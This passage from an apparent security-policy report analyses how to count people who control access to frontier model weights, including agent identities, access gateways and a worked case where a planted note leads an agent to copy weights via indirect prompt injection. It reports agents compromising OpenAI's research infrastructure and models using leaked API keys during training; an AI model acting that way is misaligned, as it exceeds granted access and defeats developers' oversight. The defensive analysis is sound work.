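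We know about the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu because somebody put the weights on the internet. A government or rival company that stole weights would want to keep them to itself. Suppose that enthusiasts with authorised copies carry out ten thefts, nine of which become public, and spies using service accounts carry out another ten, only one of which does. People with authorised copies will then seem to be behind 90 percent of thefts, when the true share is half. These numbers are invented, but the bias is probably real, and it makes counting the people with access seem a better measure of the risk than it is.

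The victim may not know about a theft either. METR missed three weeks of very heavy use, and copying a checkpoint may leave less evidence than that, because the log entry can look like an ordinary model load. The value of a company's statement that it found "no evidence" of theft depends on what the company logged and how long it kept the logs.

Companies also have different reasons to publish. LiteLLM and TanStack had to warn the people who had installed their packages. Mercor wrote to the experts whose personal information was affected, and a copy of its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) is on a Massachusetts government website. The theft of a checkpoint wouldn't necessarily affect any customer's software or personal records, so a developer might have less reason to tell the public. METR showed its report to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor changes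 to the wording in response. That seems reasonable for an organisation that handles other companies' secrets, but it means interested parties saw the report before the public did.

Early reports can be wrong about whether an incident involved a person's access or a machine's. LiteLLM first suspected that somebody had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, which would have made this a case about a person's access. Within days, Dholakia and Jaff attributed it to keys stored in the pipeline. LiteLLM also corrected some of its first statements about the October attack. Mercor called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool" in its notice, apparently confusing it with Trivy. A researcher who sorted incidents into human and machine cases could get different totals from the first and final reports.

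Finally, there is no count of attempts. In May 2026, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, phishing and automated searches for flaws. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could have revealed unpublished evaluation data, including some from sensitive models. The attackers tested the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. An independent researcher found and reported it. Most organisations would probably not have published such a near miss.

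Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate how often attacks on machine credentials succeed, or compare that rate with the rate for attacks on people. Even a complete list of successful attacks could mislead, because machine credentials could appear more often simply by being more numerous, not easier to obtain. If a company has 100 machine credentials for every employee, and each credential is as likely to be stolen as an employee is to be bribed, it will have on average 100 credential thefts for every bribed employee.

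## AI agents that work under machine identities

In most of these incidents, people used credentials that belonged to software, but in the Hugging Face breach the intruders were AI agents. Developers also use agents for ordinary research and engineering, such as writing code, launching experiments and diagnosing failed jobs. An agent needs an account for this work, and it is harder to identify the people behind that account than the people behind an ordinary job's account.

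### Why an agent is harder to trace to a person

If an ordinary evaluation job copies a checkpoint to the wrong place, an investigator can find the line of code responsible and look up who wrote and approved it. The investigator would learn much less from an agent's code, which is typically a loop that gives the model a task, carries out the action the model proposes, returns the result and prompts it for the next action. The same loop could summarise a meeting or launch an experiment.

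According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, agents differ from earlier software in four ways. They use tools with real access rights, take many steps without checking back with a person, hand tasks and credentials to other agents, and read and write documents, emails and web pages.

The number of steps matters because an access system checks each request separately. An agent might have permission to read a checkpoint for a test and to upload files to a folder that a partner company can open. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent upload the checkpoint to that folder, which nobody would have approved.

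A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and may confuse the two. Someone who plants a command in a document can therefore steer any agent that reads and obeys it, an attack called indirect prompt injection. This can turn the agent into a confused deputy, which uses its own access rights to carry out the attacker's request.

Even without interference, the person who starts an agent may decide little of what it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents were given a research problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum, for a total of over 800 hours. Whoever launched them chose the problem but not the experiments, and any agent's post could change what the other eight did next.

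### How many agents developers run

In September 2026, Anthropic gave the most concrete figure. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports over 30,000 "at the company", without limiting the figure to one platform. The company-wide total could be higher.

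Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

A monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. If about 30,000 agents ran throughout the month, each made around 45 decisions an hour, far too many for someone who had launched several agents to follow. Another system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks. Staff see about 50 of those. Mint doesn't report how many of the blocked actions involved access to sensitive files.

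OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' running time instead of their number. It reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August. With an eight-hour workday, that is 24.8 hours of agent work per person, or about one agent running around the clock per member. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time.

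Use varied widely around that average. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. OpenAI also notes that agents launch subagents, so one request from a researcher may start several agents.

### Can these agents read weights?

Neither company's figures show that any of these agents has the right to read model weights. An agent needs a model to choose its actions, but it can query that model through a server with an inference credential, so all 30,000 agents could work without being able to open a checkpoint. The total also doesn't show whether the agents share one service account, have one each, or use their users' accounts.

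Some AI agents work closely with programs that read weights. One of OpenAI's categories of agent work covers training runs, evaluation runs and serving, and the company reports a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs. An agent that monitors a training run may need only its logs, but one that restarts the run after a crash needs permission to start a job under an account that can load the last checkpoint. That permission would give the agent indirect access to the weights, even if it had no right to read them itself.

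OpenAI also says that on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service used for training. It then restored the service with more restrictions. The compromise makes it harder to assume that agents can access only what their developer intended. But OpenAI doesn't say that the agents reached any weights, and a container service might hold only the isolated environments where models practise, while the weights are on other machines.

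### Three ways to act through a gateway

The gateway that Kumar and colleagues built for their company's internal tools handles requests from people, agents and scheduled programs at the same address. Their paper distinguishes three cases by whose identity reaches the system behind the gateway.

| Case | What the gateway checks | Whose rights the system behind it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A user acts as themselves | Whether the user's role allows the tool | The user's |
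| Automation uses a service account | Whether the service account's role allows the tool | The service account's |
| A user acts through a service account | Whether the user may use that service account | The service account's |

An employee who asks an assistant to summarise their unread mail acts under their own identity. When they log in, the gateway keeps the token and gives their software only a session reference, which can't be used to contact the mail system directly. If an agent makes the request for them, it inherits the user's role and can't exceed it. The gateway can then use a token that names both the user and the agent. If that agent passes the task to another, the next token also names the second agent, so the whole chain is recorded.

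A program that compiles a calendar digest every night runs without a user present, so it logs in with its own service account. If the calendar system requires a key, an administrator has already stored it in the gateway, and the program never receives it. The gateway doesn't let such a program act as a particular person. The gateway's log records the service account, and nothing in the request can be traced to a person.

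In the remaining case, a person is present but the work runs under a service account. The gateway attaches the account's credential only after checking that the person may use the account, so that the tool doesn't become a confused deputy.

Kumar and colleagues report that a single query of their central log showed what every agent had done for every user in the previous month. This is useful evidence that a large company can keep such records, but it comes from the people who built the gateway, and they give no figures on wrong decisions or on requests that bypassed it. The check is also limited because, once a person has passed it, the storage system receives only the service account's identity. If that account can read every checkpoint, an agent working for anyone on the list can too, even if that person meant it to read only one.

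### An agent starts an evaluation job

Suppose a researcher, Nadia, asks an agent to find out why a new checkpoint does worse on a coding test than the last one. The agent can't read weights, but it is allowed to start evaluation jobs, which run under a service account that can read them. The agent reads the test results and the team's notes, writes a settings file and starts a job. The job loads both checkpoints and returns the scores.

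The gateway's log records that Nadia used the evaluation account. The storage log records only that the evaluation account read two checkpoints, because the job opened the files several minutes later. An investigator needs a job number that appears in both logs to connect the two records, and also needs the agent's name to learn that an agent chose the settings. Kumar and colleagues describe the token that names both user and agent for cases where users act as themselves. Nadia used the evaluation account, so a developer would have to add the agent's name to the record.

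Suppose a colleague, Tom, has written in the team's notes that evaluation jobs should save a copy of the model to a shared folder, to speed up later tests. Tom can open that folder but has no permission to run evaluations. The agent follows the note and adds a copying step to the job. Nadia is allowed to use the evaluation account, so the gateway's check succeeds, and every later system receives a valid request. Tom now has the weights, and neither the gateway's log nor the storage log contains his name.

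If the evaluation account runs only fixed code that returns scores, as in the improved version of the worked count, Tom's note has no effect. The agent can still choose which checkpoint to test, but it can't add a copying step. Asking Nadia to approve each job might also work, but with dozens of jobs a day she would probably stop reading the settings.

### Who should be counted

A developer could count the person who launched the agent, everyone who can influence it, or the agent itself. To compare these options, suppose that 40 researchers are allowed to launch agents like Nadia's, that 260 other employees can edit the notes and code those agents read, and that the agents run 5,000 times a month.

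| Who is counted | People | Separate agent entries |
|---|---|---|
| Those who may launch the agents | 40 | None |
| Everyone who can influence them | 300 employees, and possibly outsiders | None |
| The agents themselves | None | Between 1 and 5,000 |

**The person who launched it** is the easiest answer to apply, because a launch leaves a record and the person can explain what they asked for. This answer also gives that person a reason to limit an agent's rights before starting it. On longer tasks, the launcher may well have taken part in the work. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

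But Nadia didn't ask for a copy of the model, and this rule would identify her and miss Tom. Nobody launches a scheduled agent on the day it runs, and the person who set it up may have done so a year earlier. A subagent is launched by another agent, so the developer has to follow the chain back to a person, and Kurtz and Krawiecka say that organisations rarely assign responsibility explicitly along such chains. An agent may also use an identity that its launcher never gave it. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in September that models in training had used leaked keys.

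The definition of a controller best fits everyone who can influence the agent. An engineer who can change the code that runs under an account controls that account, and for an agent, a line in the notes can have the same effect as a line of code. Under this rule, Tom is a controller, and so are the people who write the standing instructions that every agent receives. They may have more influence than any single launcher.

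It is hard to decide where to stop when counting the people who can influence an agent. If the agents read public web pages, almost anyone in the world could try to influence them, and a count of several billion is no use to a security team. Influence through text is also less certain than influence through code, because merged code runs every time, whereas an agent may ignore a planted command or a monitor may block the action.

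A planted sentence that rarely misleads an agent can still succeed if agents read it often enough. Suppose it misleads an agent once in every hundred readings. If agents read it 300 times, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, provided that the readings are independent and nobody removes the sentence first. It would therefore be a mistake to leave people out of the count of those who control the agents because their influence usually fails. A better way to lower the count is to stop agents that can reach the weights from reading anything outsiders can edit. The developer could then count the employees who can edit the rest and try to reduce that number.

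*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Trantor Labs, argues for giving long-lived agents their own identities. If an agent works for six months and gets a new key every month, a log that identifies it by its key seems to show six different actors. With a permanent identity, the log shows one actor, and earlier entries keep the right name when the agent's keys or software change. A separate identity also lets an administrator give an agent fewer rights than its user has, or shut it down without locking the user out.

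Wang and colleagues don't think every agent needs an identity of its own. For a computation that exists for a single request, the identity of the application that made it may be enough. Nadia's agents might then share one entry, while an agent that looks after the training cluster for months would have its own. The researchers say their software only partly meets the design. One of the gaps is in linking past records to the permanent identity, which is what an investigator would most want.

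A permanent name can also make an agent seem more constant than it is. If the developer replaces the agent's model, the entry stays the same, but the agent may behave quite differently.

The bigger objection is that an entry for an agent doesn't identify any person. An agent belongs in the identity inventory if it can read weights itself. Nadia's agent can only start a job that reads them, so the developer would find its account in the first round of the search for controllers and would then have to keep searching for the people who control the agent. A developer that stopped at the agent would have a record of what happened but no person to question about it.

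Separate entries could even weaken a two-person rule. If one agent proposes a change to the serving code and another approves it, the log shows two identities, even if Nadia launched both and has in effect approved her own change. If two different people launched the agents, one sentence from Tom could still mislead both if they use the same model and read the same notes.
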